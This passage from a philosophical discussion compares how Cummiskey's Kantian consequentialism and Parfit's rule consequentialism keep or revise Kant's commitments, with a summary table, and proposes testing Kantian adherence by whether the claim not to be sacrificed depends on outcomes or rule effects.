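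Rule consequentialism may agree with Kant about many cases. Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, thinks it would probably include a rule against killing innocent people. A surgeon who followed this rule would not cut up one patient to save five, whereas Cummiskey's theory gives the patient less protection. But on Parfit's view we should follow the rule because things go best when people accept it, while Kant thinks the surgeon owes it to the patient not to kill him.

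The table shows what each theory keeps.

| Kant's commitment | Cummiskey | Parfit |
|---|---|---|
| Morality binds us whatever we want | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Moral requirements come from the rational will | Keeps it | Replaces it with reasons that come from what is valuable |
| The capacity to reason matters more than happiness | Keeps it | Does not require it |
| Right action must fit universal law | Keeps it, but thinks it allows consequentialism | Keeps it in a revised form |
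| We may not sacrifice an innocent person to save more people | Gives it up | Probably keeps it as a rule, because of its results |

A review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* says Parfit's larger aim is to show that the best versions of Kantianism, contractualism and rule consequentialism agree about which acts are wrong, a shared view he calls the Triple Theory. Parfit (2017) denies that he is abandoning Kant, and compares his revisions to throwing a ship's cargo overboard to save the passengers and crew. *Can There Be a Kantian Consequentialism?* (2009) argues that Parfit misrepresents Kant's project and that no genuinely Kantian theory could lead to consequentialism.

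Cummiskey and Parfit could both qualify for the second of the four grades of adherence, since each accepts some form of Kant's basic principle, so that grade is too generous as a test of who is a Kantian. A better test is whether a theory makes a person's claim not to be sacrificed depend on how much good the sacrifice would do, or on how well a rule against it works. Herman, Hill, Wood and Hanna all make exceptions to Kant's rules, but they do not make that claim depend on either. Cummiskey makes it depend on the first and Parfit on the second, so their theories are better described as consequentialist theories with Kantian foundations.
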